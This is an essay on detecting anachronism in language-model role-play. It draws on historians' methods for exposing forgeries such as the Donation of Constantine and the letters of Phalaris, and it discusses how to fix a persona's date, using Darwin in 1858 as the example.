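# Anachronism detection as a test of persona fidelity in language model role-play

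## What it means to keep a simulated person in their own time

People often ask large language models to write as somebody else, such as Napoleon, a Victorian governess, or a wizard from a novel. That character is the *persona*. The *persona's date* is the moment from which the persona speaks, and the persona should know of nothing later. Anachronism detection tests how well the model keeps to that date. A person or a program checks the replies for anything that does not belong to the time.

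In an invented exchange, a user tells a chatbot to answer as a nurse in a London hospital in 1925 and asks how she treats an infected wound. She replies that she bathes it, changes the dressing and hopes it heals, because Dr Fleming will not discover penicillin for another three years. She adds that the work is heavy and half the nurses on the ward are close to burnout, but at least the National Health Service pays for the bandages.

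Her remark about Fleming is a *factual anachronism* because it shows knowledge of an event, discovery or person that came after the persona's date. "Burnout" is a *lexical anachronism*, a word, sense, phrase or turn of style not yet in use. Engineers used the word earlier, but the sense of exhaustion from one's work dates from the 1970s. The National Health Service, which opened in 1948, is an *institutional anachronism*, an office, law, title, currency, organisation or custom placed in a time when it did not yet, or no longer, exist.

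A fourth kind, the *conceptual anachronism*, is harder to identify. It is an assumption, category or attitude that people of the time did not have or could hardly have had. If the nurse had added that of course she explains the risks of every treatment and lets the patient choose, each word might pass for 1925, but the assumption behind them probably would not. The word "hardly" leaves room for argument, since an unusual nurse might have thought this way.

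### How a language model plays a person

The nurse's slips come from how language models are trained. The training procedure shows the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its *parameters*, to make the actual word slightly more probable. It repeats this across a vast body of text from many periods, most of it recent. Training on a nursing manual from the 1890s adjusts the same parameters as training on last year's medical advice, and the procedure does not separate the two by date.

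Playing a persona usually adds only more text. Someone writes a prompt, such as "I want you to act like Ludwig van Beethoven", and the model continues from there. At each step it computes

P(next word | persona prompt, question, reply so far; θ)

where θ stands for the parameters. The persona appears among the conditions, before the semicolon. θ is the same for the nurse, for Napoleon and for an assistant explaining antibiotics to a student this morning. There is no separate store of what the nurse knows, no list from which someone has struck out penicillin. When a reply leaves penicillin out, it does so because "nurse" and "1925" made the mention improbable enough. The prompt has to achieve that for every later thing that might come up, and its author will not have thought of most of them.

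*ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a framework for replaying stories with simulated characters, starts from the premise that a character's behaviour reflects both the assigned persona and the default dispositions of the model playing it. Those defaults can fill in where the prompt gives no guidance, and for a persona from 1925 they presumably reflect a much later period. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) describes the danger as the import of "contemporary knowledge, assumptions, styles, or norms", which is close to the kinds of anachronism above.

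*Leakage* is the usual word for the appearance in a reply of knowledge that the model has but the persona should lack. Leakage can be implicit. If the nurse of 1925 remarked, unprompted, that doctors ought to take more interest in moulds, she would mention nothing later than her time, but her choice of subject would reflect the discovery of penicillin in 1928. Leakage that shapes a judgement, an emphasis or a prediction without being stated is *hindsight*.

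Broadstreet's *History LLMs*, an essay on the use of language models in historical research, compares the model to a historian of the Munich Agreement of 1938, who cannot un-know the Second World War and the Holocaust. It concludes that no prompt can fully remove hindsight from a model trained on modern text. *TimeCapsule* (2026) goes further and argues that a model must be "structurally incapable of knowing the present" to simulate the past authentically. Both works argue for training models on old text alone, and a strong version of the problem helps their case. A prompt doesn't delete the model's later knowledge, but it may still keep that knowledge out of the model's responses, and how often it does so has to be measured.

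### The right person at the wrong time

*Persona fidelity* is how closely a model's replies match what the persona could and would have said. Temperament, opinions and habits of speech shape what a person would say, and their time and place limit what they could say. Most research on role-play has studied what a persona would say.

In *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior*, Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025) give a model a personality, such as "extroverted" or "agreeable", and split its reply into sentences. A second model then scores each sentence from 1 to 5 on that trait. They measure accuracy as the share of sentences that score within the range for the assigned personality, which is 3.67 to 5 for a high level of a trait. This reveals inconsistencies that a single score for the whole reply would hide, such as an essay that swings between party-going and solitude when the character is supposed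 to be moderately extroverted.

Suppose the prompt had also called the London nurse agreeable, and all three sentences of her reply scored 4. Her accuracy would be three out of three, despite the anachronistic mention of penicillin. Shin and colleagues built the measure to assess traits, which aren't tied to a period, so a model can get a perfect score without being able to keep a persona in its own time.

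A simulated person can also be anachronistic while stating only correct facts about their life. For example, a simulated Beethoven speaking in 1800 might answer a question about his symphonies by describing the Ninth and its choir, though he didn't finish it until 1824. A test that checks statements against the facts of his life will pass this answer, because the description is true of Beethoven, even though it wasn't yet true in 1800. The sources developers use to build characters make this mistake likely. An encyclopedia article describes a whole life in retrospect, and a character built from it will bring that whole life into every conversation unless something limits it to a date.

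A character's values can be anachronistic too. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that most earlier tests treat a character as fixed, and that those tied to a point in the story mostly test what the character knows by then. Their benchmark, *ArcANE*, is built from novels and uses the same question at several stages of a character's story. In one case, a former bully of Harry Potter's gets in touch ten years later and asks for help. The reference answers have Harry refuse at an early stage of his development, hesitate in the middle and agree near the end. All three answers fit his personality, but the last would be an anachronism if the Harry of the first book gave it.

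Period flavour can mislead in much the same way, because it is easy to produce and readers like it. A grading rubric in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) counts a reply as a voice from the past only if it speaks as a person living in the era and applies that person's view of the world to the substance of the answer. A reply fails if it talks about the era from outside, or if it only adds old vocabulary or "a single old-timey object".

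### Where the failure matters

In July 2026 the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library opened Talk to TR, an exhibit in which a life-sized digital Roosevelt on an LED wall answers visitors' spoken questions. Close to 5,000 people used it in the first two weeks. In *The Living Library*, Wang, Ronchi Darre and colleagues (2026) describe how they built it. They explicitly required it to avoid anachronism, so Roosevelt must not refer to people, events or concepts from after his lifetime, nor sound like a modern AI assistant. His prompt lists modern words and topics to avoid. When a visitor raises a modern subject, one component looks for an older parallel in a catalogue of 108 stories about him, and the system retrieves passages from the archive to support the answer.

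In Wang and colleagues' worked example, a visitor asks the simulated Roosevelt about social media. He repeats the phrase as something the visitor has said, then talks about the press, saying, "In my day the newspapers were my bully pulpit". The reply contains no fact from after 1919, the year he died. But "in my day" suggests that he is looking back on his own era, so it is unclear when he is supposed to be speaking. Wang and colleagues say they do not know how often he lapses, and that finding out would require systematically annotating his replies against the sources.

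The visitors are poorly placed to do that checking, since many of them came to learn about the period. Schools are in a similar position. The company Humy.ai advertises interviews with more than 1,200 AI historical figures on its page *Social Studies AI Platform for K-12 Teachers*. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Chronologic*, a benchmark for how well models represent the past, that a student who asks a model to speak for an earlier age cannot easily tell an accurate answer from a caricature.

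*AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine* (Sand, 2026) describes a university course that used the diary of a sixteen-year-old Japanese girl who wrote in August 1944 about the fall of Saipan. She was working in an aircraft factory in the Japanese countryside and hoped to be no weaker than the women who had died on the island. Sand, a historian at Georgetown University, asked three chatbots what she had written. He asked about her rather than having the chatbots play her, so this was not role-play. One of them, Gemini, placed her on Saipan and invented a diary that moved from "pride and duty" to "profound disillusionment". Sand attributes the error to the pull of the most popular sources. Hindsight may also have contributed, because we tend to expect disillusionment from people when we know how their war ended. A student who read only Gemini's account would not learn that the girl had been a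 patriot.

Social scientists, by contrast, want simulated people because they cannot survey the dead. Varnum, Baumard and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools*, proposed simulating populations of historical participants whose answers might reflect the psychology of past societies. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, point out that researchers cannot put new questions to an archive, and that living witnesses have also lived through everything since the period being studied. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens imagine an experiment on the New Woman novel, the fiction about independent women that may have changed attitudes to marriage around 1900. Researchers could train one model with those novels and another without them, then compare the two models' answers about marriage.

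One such simulation, in *Deterministic Narrative Gravity* (Colmenero-Fernández and Ortega Alvarado, 2026), is set in a forge in a hillfort in north-western Iberia in the first century BC. Artai, a young warrior, has come for a sword that the blacksmith Enko has repaired. The researchers run three versions to see how the two bargain. In the first Artai has the money, in the second he has lost part of it at dice, and in the third he has none and his life depends on the sword. The paper says that a simulation nobody can audit "cannot function as scientific evidence, regardless of its narrative plausibility". Anachronism can make a plausible scene worthless as evidence. If Artai haggles like a modern customer, the archaeologist learns about modern customers rather than people of the first century BC.

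The risk is clearest when the research question is about time. Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans (2024), in *In Silico Sociology*, simulated American liberals and conservatives of 2019 to ask whether the political divide over COVID-19 was already latent in the way people talked before the pandemic. Their design depends on using a model trained on text published through 2019, because a model trained on news from 2020 could have reproduced the answer from its training data, and the output would have looked like a forecast. Most historical work has no equally clean check. Varnum, in an interview with Scientific American, called the problem "tricky, for sure" and suggested comparing simulated answers with other historical records where these exist.

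Lapses also occur in games, where the stakes are lower. The 2025 online martial-arts game *Where Winds Meet* has characters that run on chatbots. According to PC Gamer's *Wuxia MMO Where Winds Meet is full of AI chatbot NPCs*, a player asked one of them, Zhao Dali, what to cook with ketchup and potatoes. He suggested deep-frying the potatoes, then conceded that there was no ketchup in the Song dynasty, because "Tomatoes weren't known in China back then."

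He is right about the tomatoes, but he let potatoes pass, which also come from the Americas and reached China centuries later. A man of the time also couldn't say "back then" about his own period, or know that his country lacked a fruit he had never heard of. The dynasty is doubtful too, because in Epic Games Store's *How Where Winds Meet Brings Chinese Wuxia Fantasy To The Open World*, the game's lead designer places the story in the disordered decades between the Tang and the Song, which began in 960. These mistakes weaken the illusion, which some players plainly enjoy breaking. Such mistakes can do more harm in a novel or a detective game, where a character who knows the ending can give it away.

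### "Character hallucination"

In *Character-LLM*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) called this family of errors *character hallucination*. They trained a separate copy of a small language model for each of nine characters, including Beethoven, Cleopatra, Isaac Newton and Lord Voldemort. They noticed that a model brings far more knowledge to a role than the character could have had. In their example, a person from ancient Rome who is asked how to write Python, the programming language, should be confused "rather than deliberately start coding".

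The term "hallucination" is a little odd here, because in discussions of language models it normally means a confident falsehood. The Roman's code might run well, and the error is that a Roman could not have written it.

As a remedy, Shao and colleagues added what they called protective scenes to the training material, in which an inquisitive visitor keeps pressing the character about things outside the character's world and the character responds with ignorance and bewilderment. They describe this as teaching the model to forget, but they also write of the trained characters "pretending to be unaware". The second description seems more accurate, because the scenes train the model to answer in a certain way without guaranteeing that it loses the knowledge.

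Asking a simulated Roman or Beethoven about Python is also an easy test. The gap in time is enormous, the entire subject is out of bounds, and the question itself mentions something modern, so a model could pass by acting baffled whenever computers come up. The question to the London nurse contained nothing later than 1925, and she brought up penicillin herself. Coarse checks are still used where they are sufficient. One condition in the rubric from *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* checks for things like smartphones, the internet or a reply that identifies itself as an AI, and the nurse would probably pass.

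Finer checks need a method for finding anachronisms that neither the question nor the voice makes obvious. Historians developed one to expose forged documents. It is unclear whether their techniques would also work for evaluating a language model, which has no single author and can produce a new document on request. If they do, it is also unclear what the failures would show about how a model represents time and whom it is playing when the nurse mentions penicillin.

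## How historians expose forgeries by anachronism

For centuries, popes could cite the Donation of Constantine as evidence that the emperor Constantine, who reigned from 306 to 337, had given them the western half of his empire. In this decree, the newly baptised emperor gives Pope Sylvester authority over all other churches, together with Rome, Italy and the western provinces, and announces that he will move his own seat to the East. Hardly anyone in the West doubted the decree between the ninth century and the fifteenth.

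Lorenzo Valla, an Italian scholar of Latin, attacked the Donation of Constantine in 1440 in a discourse that Christopher Coleman translated as *The treatise of Lorenzo Valla on the Donation of Constantine* (1922). Valla was secretary to a king who was fighting the pope over Italian territory, which gave him a motive. Nicholas of Cusa had made part of the case about seven years earlier, but Valla went through the decree phrase by phrase and asked whether Constantine or his secretaries could have written each one. A tester checks a simulated nurse's replies in much the same way, so it matters which of Valla's arguments hold.

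### Satraps in Rome

In the forged Donation of Constantine, the emperor acts "together with all our satraps", the Senate, the nobles and the people. Satraps governed the provinces of the Persian empire. Lorenzo Valla calls the forger a "numskull" and a "blockhead", and says he has never read of a satrap at Rome or in any Roman province.

This institutional argument has held up well. Wolfram Brandes reexamined it in an appendix to Fried's *Donation of Constantine and Constitutum Constantini* (2007). He found no Roman satraps before the end of the tenth century, except in a corner of Armenia where the emperor Justinian abolished them in 536. He also found that Pope Paul I used the word in 758 for the followers of a Lombard duke, and that the scribe of a Bavarian deed of 763 used it for a duke's nobles. A writer accustomed to that sense could have put satraps at Constantine's court without noticing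 the anachronism, much as anyone describing a tired nurse might easily write "burnout".

Valla's best argument concerns Constantinople. The decree places the pope above four other great bishoprics, including Constantinople. Yet Constantine is supposedly speaking within days of his baptism, when the city was not yet "named Constantinople, nor founded, nor planned". A reader can catch this error from the decree alone, because further down Constantine declares that a city ought to be built in his name in the East. The error is also institutional, since the city's bishop gained his high rank only in 381.

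Valla's arguments about titles are less reliable. He was right that "Pope" was not yet the distinctive title of the bishop of Rome. He also objected that a person could only be born a patrician, and that the books in which people receive the title deal with times after Constantine. But the Greek historian Zosimus, writing around 500, credits Constantine with creating the honour. If Zosimus is right, the anachronism is a couple of decades at most, rather than centuries.

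The lexical arguments are also mixed. Valla noticed a clumsy construction, *decernimus quod uti debeant* ("we decree that they should use") for *decernimus ut utantur*, and remarked that boors of his own day still talked that way. He also did not understand *banna*, the forger's word for banners. Both observations point to later Latin. Coleman's introduction to Valla lists more such evidence, including one example Valla did not mention. The forger used *retro*, which means "backwards" in classical Latin, to refer to the future, as Romans did in the later eighth century.

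Much of the rest of Valla's case shows only that the forger had bad taste. Valla measured the decree against Cicero and against Lactantius, an elegant Christian writer of Constantine's time, and treated any departure from them as a sign of fraud. Late Roman emperors regularly called themselves "our serenity" and "our clemency" in their laws, but Valla mocked the phrase "clemency of our imperial serenity" because he thought an emperor would have spoken of grandeur and majesty. Many of the imperial laws collected in the Theodosian Code of 438 close with the word "given", but he insisted that "given at Rome" belongs at the end of a letter and not of a decree. He made both mistakes because he was comparing an official document with literature.

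Two of Valla's factual arguments are good. In the Donation of Constantine, the emperor provides for the lamps in the Roman churches of Peter and Paul, at a time when, Valla says, Christians had only secret meeting places. Near the end, Constantine also reports having laid the signed page on the body of St Peter, so the page describes something that happened after it was finished. The digital Roosevelt makes a similar mistake when he talks about "my day", as if his own time were already past.

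One of Valla's worst arguments is the one he thought sufficient by itself to discredit the decree. The date at the end makes Constantine consul that year. Valla reasoned that since consuls took office in January, the decree dates from March, and leprosy develops slowly, Constantine must have accepted the consulship as a leper, which no leper would do. He also argued at length about whether Thrace lies to the north or the east. Worse, he supported his case with a letter from Pope Melchiades, Sylvester's predecessor, which scholars now reject as a forgery from the same ninth-century collection that spread the Donation. The decree's references to satraps and Constantinople are enough to expose it without these arguments.

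### A tyrant who borrowed from an unbuilt town

Phalaris ruled the Sicilian city of Agrigentum in the sixth century BC and had a reputation for roasting people inside a bronze bull. In the 1690s the English statesman Sir William Temple praised a collection of letters attributed to Phalaris as some of the oldest and best prose in existence. Temple thought only a real tyrant could have shown such fierceness and scorn for his enemies. In *A Dissertation upon the Epistles of Phalaris, Themistocles, Socrates, Euripides, and Others* (1697), Richard Bentley showed that a teacher of rhetoric had written the letters many centuries after Phalaris.

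Ancient writers disagreed by more than eighty years about when Phalaris ruled. The earlier date would have been enough to show that the letters were forged, because Phalaris could not then have corresponded with Pythagoras. Bentley instead granted the later date, which ends the reign around 550 BC, so every error he went on to find was an error even on the dating most favorable to the letters.

Bentley found many anachronisms in the letters attributed to the tyrant Phalaris. Phalaris expects a loan from the people of Phintia, a town that a ruler founded and named after himself more than 270 years after Phalaris died. He gives his doctor ten pairs of Thericlean cups, which were named after a potter from the time of Aristophanes, more than 120 years after Phalaris. He defeats the people of Zancle and writes to the people of Messana as if these were two cities, but Messana was Zancle's later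 name. He complains of poets who write tragedies against him, though Thespis staged the first tragedy about twelve years after Phalaris died.

The money in the letters is also wrong. Phalaris deals in talents with other Sicilians and evidently means Attic (Athenian) talents, worth 6,000 drachmas each. According to Bentley's sources, a Sicilian talent was worth only three drachmas, so no Sicilian would have left it unclear which he meant. The writer does specify Attic money in one letter, which makes his failure to do so elsewhere harder to excuse.

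The letters are also in the wrong dialect. Agrigentum spoke Doric Greek, but Phalaris writes in a late form of Attic, even about his household accounts. Defenders had replied that other Dorians, such as the philosopher Ocellus, wrote in Attic too. Bentley answered that an ancient anthologist had quoted passages of Ocellus in Doric, so Ocellus wrote in his own dialect and a copyist later turned the whole book into ordinary Greek. This disposes of the example but weakens Bentley's own point a little, because a copyist could have changed the dialect of Phalaris's letters too. A change of dialect would not explain, however, why the letters mention a loan from a town that did not yet exist.

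Bentley considered style one of the weaker kinds of evidence. He called judgements from style alone "commonly nice and uncertain", where "nice" means over-delicate. Even the great scholar Scaliger had once published verses as the work of an ancient tragedian, and his friend Muretus then confessed to writing them.

### Hermes and the charters

Late vocabulary is weaker evidence of forgery when a text might be a translation, because a translation's words are later than the original. Renaissance readers revered a set of Greek treatises attributed to Hermes Trismegistus, supposedly an Egyptian sage about as old as Moses. If the Greek looked late, a late translator might have been responsible. In 1614, Isaac Casaubon, a French scholar working in London, pointed to echoes of Plato and the New Testament, abstract terms from late Greek, and a mention of the sculptor Phidias, who lived in the fifth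 century BC. He also noticed wordplay that works only in Greek, which is hard to attribute to a translator because it suggests that the author was thinking in Greek.

Casaubon placed the treatises around the end of the first century AD, and modern scholars put them between then and the third century. He treated the collection as one work, but the English philosopher Ralph Cudworth objected in 1678 that it was a set of separate treatises. The mention of Phidias in one of them is therefore little evidence for the date of the others.

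Historians have an advantage with legal documents, because offices that issue many of them tend to repeat themselves. The study of charters and similar documents, called diplomatics, took shape in 1681 with a treatise by the French monk Jean Mabillon. A Jesuit scholar had cast doubt on early royal charters from the abbey of Saint-Denis, and Mabillon responded by working out what genuine charters looked like. Scholars using this method compare a suspect document with documents known to be genuine from the same office and decade. They check the ruler's titles, the opening invocation, the standard phrases, the witnesses, the seal and the date format. If Charlemagne calls himself emperor in a charter dated 780, something is wrong, because he became emperor on Christmas Day 800. If the year of the reign and the year of the tax cycle don't match, someone may have calculated them afterwards.

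Other imperial decrees are a better standard than Cicero for judging the Donation. Anyone who had used them would have accepted "our serenity" and looked harder at the date. The decree names Constantine, consul for the fourth time, and Gallicanus as the consuls of the year. Constantine held his fourth consulship in 315 with a different colleague, and Gallicanus was consul in 317, so no year matches the date. Valla only thought it strange that both men should be consul for the fourth time together. Even that objection depended on his copy of the decree. In the version Coleman prints beside Valla's discourse, "for the fourth time" applies only to Constantine.

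### Prophecy after the event

The philosopher Porphyry, writing against the Christians in the late third century, dated the Book of Daniel by its predictions. The book presents Daniel as a Jewish exile in Babylon in the sixth century BC who foresees the history of later kingdoms. Porphyry argued that the author lived in Judaea under Antiochus IV, the king who desecrated the Temple in Jerusalem in 167 BC. He said the author related true history up to Antiochus, and that anything beyond that was false because the author could not know the future. Porphyry's book is lost, but Jerome reported the argument in order to answer it.

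The eleventh chapter of Daniel shows the pattern most clearly. It follows the wars between the kings of Syria and Egypt in detail, through marriages, invasions and the desecration of the Temple. It then predicts that the Syrian king will invade Egypt again and die in Palestine. Antiochus fought no such campaign, and he died in Persia late in 164 BC. Most modern scholars therefore date the chapter to the few years between the desecration and his death.

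This method is unusually informative because it can limit a text's date in both directions. The last correct prediction gives the earliest date, and the first wrong one suggests the latest, assuming that an author who knew better would have written something else. The method also assumes that people cannot foresee the future in detail. Jerome believed in prophecy, so he took the accuracy of the visions to show only how good a prophet Daniel was. Hindsight tests on language models rely on the same assumption, but it is not in dispute for a simulated Londoner of 1925. If the Londoner's forecasts are detailed and correct up to the 2020s, they are not based on what was known in 1925.

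### What one anachronism proves

Suppose that a text has datable features, and that each one, such as a town, a title or a sense of a word, first became available at some time *t*. The text in its present form cannot be older than the newest of them:

date of text ≥ max(*t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ)

Older features in the same text do not justify an earlier date, because later writers can borrow from earlier ones. This possibility is central to the dispute over who forged the Donation. Many scholars place the forgery in Rome in the 750s or 760s, because it shares phrases with papal letters of those years. Fried replies that Frankish monks could have copied such phrases from a collection of the letters. He gives more weight to two features that he cannot find so early, the name "Lateran Palace" for the pope's residence and the form of Constantine's triumphal title, which probably became current only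 after 830. He therefore places the forgery in the Frankish kingdom in the 830s, though he admits that much of his reconstruction is hypothesis. To set a latest date, historians need other evidence, such as a surviving manuscript or a quotation, and this shows that the text was circulating by the middle of the ninth century.

The rule also makes a text easier to refute than to authenticate. A genuine text contains nothing later than its date, so one well-established anachronism is enough to refute it. Finding none proves much less, because the forger may have been careful or lucky, or the text may be too short and general to contain anything datable. Scaliger, for example, presumably saw nothing wrong with his friend's verses.

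The argument then depends on the word "sound", and defenders of suspect texts have several replies. Someone may have inserted the offending passage later. Valla's opponents could have said this of Constantinople, which is one name in a list and could be deleted without disturbing the rest, but the satraps are harder to remove because they appear in more than one place. A copyist may also have updated or damaged the language. The historian Imre Boba points out that the Donation is only the final part of a longer medieval text, and Valla worked from an abridged version in a handbook of church law, so a defender could say that he judged a bad copy. Such replies can explain a modern spelling or a renamed town, but they are much less useful when the anachronism is part of what the text is about.

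Another defence is that words, customs and objects are usually older than their first appearance in writing. This defence is stronger when the gap is small. Bentley's argument from tragedy relies on a difference of twelve years between two uncertain dates, and a lost performance before Thespis would refute it. The mention of Phintia is too early by more than 270 years, which no plausible correction could explain.

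Whether a later name is an anachronism depends on when the speaker is supposed to have lived. Two ancient biographers have Pythagoras visit the Sicilian town of Tauromenium, which did not yet exist under that name. Bentley excused them because they were writing centuries later for readers who knew the new name, just as he himself might say that Julius Caesar conquered France. He did not excuse Phalaris, who was supposed to be speaking before the town had that name.

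### Thoughts before their time

The French historian Lucien Febvre argued in a 1942 book on the religion of François Rabelais that an attitude can be as impossible for its period as a town not yet founded, even though nobody can look up when an attitude began. An earlier scholar had read Rabelais, a comic novelist who began publishing in the 1530s, as a secret atheist. Febvre called anachronism the worst of a historian's sins and set out to show that this reading was an example. "Atheist" was then a term of abuse that theologians threw at one another, and religion shaped every stage of life from baptism to burial. French also lacked words such as "causality" and "determinism", which Febvre counted among the mental tools that a reasoned unbelief would need.

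Quentin Skinner, a historian of political thought, made a narrower argument in his 1969 essay *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas*. He complained that scholars find modern doctrines in old authors who could not have intended them. Some had asked whether Marsilius of Padua, writing in 1324, believed in the separation of powers, though historians trace that doctrine to about two centuries after his death. Skinner proposed that we should not say a person meant something they could never have accepted as a description of what they meant. This restricts how we describe people but leaves open how unusual their thoughts might have been.

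The claim that people in a given period could not have thought something can become unfalsifiable. If a sixteenth-century writer seems to deny God, a follower of Febvre can answer that he must mean something else, since unbelief was impossible then, and can count the reinterpreted passage as further evidence that nobody disbelieved. Carlo Ginzburg's *The Cheese and the Worms* (1976) shows the danger of this reasoning. Inquisitors in north-eastern Italy recorded the opinions of a miller, Domenico Scandella, who told them that the world had formed out of chaos as cheese forms from milk, and that the angels had appeared in it like worms. If a chatbot playing a sixteenth-century miller had said the same, a reviewer might well have marked it down as implausible.

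A missing word is weak evidence too. Skinner himself later observed that Milton plainly cared about originality, since he promised "things unattempted yet in prose or rhyme", although English did not yet have the word. Claims of conceptual anachronism are therefore best stated as claims about how common an idea was. Few nurses in 1925 would have taken it for granted that patients choose their own treatment, so a model that gave this view to every nurse of 1925 would be wrong, even if one such nurse existed.

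### From forgers to models

Bentley traced many ancient forgeries to a classroom exercise in which students of rhetoric wrote the speeches and letters that Achilles, Medea or Alexander might have produced in a given situation. Ovid, who had the same training, wrote love letters in the voices of Penelope and other heroines, but he published them under his own name, so nobody was deceived. The exercise resembles a persona prompt and went wrong in similar ways. Even apart from their references to towns founded after Phalaris's death, Bentley found the letters of Phalaris so general and lifeless that the reader seems to be talking to "some dreaming Pedant with his elbow on his desk".

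Historians' checks carry over well to role-play. A tester can look for towns, titles, coins and word senses that are too late for the persona, choose the date most favourable to it when its date is vague, and count only gaps larger than the uncertainty. Most defences of an apparent anachronism no longer apply, because the tester has the model's exact reply, unchanged by later copying. Two still apply: words tend to be older than their first record, and a simulated Caesar who speaks English is in effect speaking in translation, so a modern word may be no worse than a translator's choice.

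Role-play tests have a different purpose, however. Valla wanted to determine whether one document of disputed origin was authentic. Everyone knows that a chatbot's Napoleon is a language model, so the useful result is the share of its replies that contain an anachronism. A single anachronism that would discredit a charter therefore counts as just one failed reply.

Repetition also makes a clean result stronger evidence than it was for Scaliger. If a fraction *p* of a model's replies contain an anachronism, the chance of seeing *n* clean replies in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of 1 per cent, the chance of 300 clean replies is only about one in twenty, so a tester who sees them has some reason to think that the true rate is lower. This assumes that the replies are independent, that the questions gave the model a fair chance to make a mistake, and that the checker would have noticed one.

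Forgers and models also make errors for different reasons. Bentley's rhetorician put Phintia in his letters because he had not read the historian who recorded its foundation. Forgers like him knew too little about the past. A model can lack the same kind of knowledge, but its training data also covers later periods, and it may mention something too early even when it has the correct date. The model playing the London nurse dated Fleming's discovery correctly, but a forger posing as a nurse of 1925 would have left the discovery out.

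## Fixing the person, the date and the rule for failure

If the London nurse had been speaking in 1930, her remark about penicillin would have been surprising but possible, because Fleming published his discovery in 1929. Whether she made a mistake depends on the date chosen for her. A test therefore starts with a written description of who the person is, the exact date, the place, the language, what the person had read or been told by then, and whom they are talking to.

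A year is often too vague a date for a persona. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had language models play ten historical figures and five period types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. Their prompt for Charles Darwin puts him in "Victorian England, ~1882" and denies him knowledge of any later science. In one sample reply, he introduces himself as "formerly of Down House in Kent". Darwin lived at Down House until he died in April 1882, so the reply seems to be set after his death. The prompt doesn't rule this out, since he was dead for most of 1882.

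### Charles Darwin on 1 June 1858

An earlier date increases the number of things Darwin should not know. On 1 June 1858 he was 49 and living at Down, and he had worked out his theory of natural selection but not published it. On 18 June, by the usual account, he received an essay by another naturalist, Alfred Russel Wallace, who had reached the same theory. The facts below come from the Darwin Correspondence Project's *The writing of "Origin"* and from letters the project has edited.

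| Subject | What Darwin knows on 1 June 1858 | What he cannot know |
|---|---|---|
| His book on species | He has written more than half of it and means to call it *Natural Selection* | He will first publish a shorter book, *On the Origin of Species*, in November 1859 |
| Alfred Russel Wallace | Wallace is collecting specimens in the Malay Archipelago, and the two men exchange letters | Wallace has arrived at natural selection, and the Linnean Society will hear both men's papers on 1 July |
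| His youngest son, Charles | Charles is about eighteen months old | Charles will die on 28 June, during an outbreak of scarlet fever |
| The botanist Robert Brown | Brown is alive | Brown will die on 10 June |

Wallace is the hardest subject to get right. A model might have Darwin deny all knowledge of him, since the famous part of their story begins on 18 June. But Darwin's letter to Wallace of 22 December 1857 is long and friendly, and discusses Wallace's own paper on species. Wallace had finished his new essay well before 1 June, but it was probably still in the post that day. A checker who asked only whether the essay existed by the persona's date would let Darwin quote from it, so the specification has to record what had reached him by then.

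Two events may or may not have happened by 1 June 1858. Darwin sent J. D. Hooker a manuscript on variation in plants with his letter of 6 May and waited nervously for the botanist's verdict. He had received it by 8 June, when he wrote to Hooker again, and was delighted. Hooker's note is lost, so nobody knows whether it came before or after 1 June. Darwin's daughter Henrietta also fell ill at the beginning of June, possibly but not certainly on the 1st.

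Historians also disagree about when Wallace's essay arrived. Darwin reported its arrival in his letter to Charles Lyell of 18 June 1858, but he wrote only "18th" on the letter, and the month comes from an endorsement. He generally left the date off letters to friends, so editors have had to infer it. H. Lewis McKinney has proposed that the essay came on 3 June. John L. Brooks thinks it may have come as early as 14 May, in which case Darwin already had it on 1 June.

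The Darwin Correspondence Project favours 18 June, partly because Darwin's letters from the preceding weeks show no sign of alarm. Scientific American's *Shipping Timetables Debunk Darwin Plagiarism Accusations* reports that John van Wyhe and a colleague, Rookmaaker, used sailing schedules to trace the essay's route and concluded that it reached Southampton on 16 June. A tester can avoid the dispute by stating in the prompt that no essay from Wallace has arrived, and by accepting any answer about Henrietta's health or Hooker's verdict. Even if Brooks is right, Darwin could not have known on 1 June about the meeting of 1 July.

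The listener matters because Darwin told different people different things. In a letter of 5 September 1857, he outlined his theory to Asa Gray and asked him not to mention it to anyone. Three months later he told Wallace that it was "too long a subject to enter on". On 18 May 1858 he wrote to Syms Covington, a former servant who had emigrated to Australia, and described his book in two plain sentences before moving on to his water cure. A simulated Darwin who says nothing about natural selection to a stranger may be discreet rather than ignorant. The listener in this example is therefore an invented visitor, a friend of Lyell's, to whom Darwin has agreed to speak freely.

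It probably helps to tell the model what stage of life the person has reached as well as the date. Song and colleagues compared six ways of preparing a model to play a character at a given chapter of a novel. All six models they tested did best with a description of how the character had changed up to that chapter, which beat the strongest alternative by 2.2 to 8.4 points out of 100. In a follow-up with three models, two did nearly as well with just a label for the current stage, which was about forty times shorter. However, the same automated process wrote the descriptions and the reference answers, which may account for part of the gain. A stage label for Darwin might be "halfway through a long book and in no hurry".

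### Three rules for questions about the future

If the visitor asks Darwin when his book will come out and how people will receive it, he could answer in three ways, each of which is correct under one rule and may be a failure under another. He could say that he doesn't know. He could say what he believed at the time, which his letters record. In December 1857 he wrote, "I do not suppose I shall publish under a couple of years", and a few months earlier he had told Gray, "I always expect my views to be received with contempt." Or he could say that the book came out in November 1859 and that booksellers ordered 250 more copies than the publisher had printed.

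The easiest rule to score is that the persona does not know the answer. *CHARM* (2026), a benchmark that asks historical characters about modern concepts, relies on this rule. But applied to every question, it makes a Darwin persona dull and leaves him with no expectations about the future. He also has to know about his own time. Under the rubric in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, a nineteenth-century persona who is asked the year must name one in the 1800s, and sidestepping the question does not count.

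Asking what the persona would have believed at the time tells a tester more, because the answer can reveal hindsight. If Darwin predicts that a rival will force him to publish a shorter book within eighteen months, the model is probably using knowledge of later events. The rule also requires him to share his contemporaries' mistakes. Sturgeon and colleagues sorted statements by whether they are true today and whether the persona would have accepted them. Their Darwin should agree with the false claim that an invisible aether carries light, and should have no access to modern facts. A language model wrote their statements, so anyone using the method should check the supposed beliefs against texts of the period.

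This rule needs evidence of what people expected, and often there is none. Darwin had no opinion about DNA, so a model playing him has to answer that he doesn't know about it.

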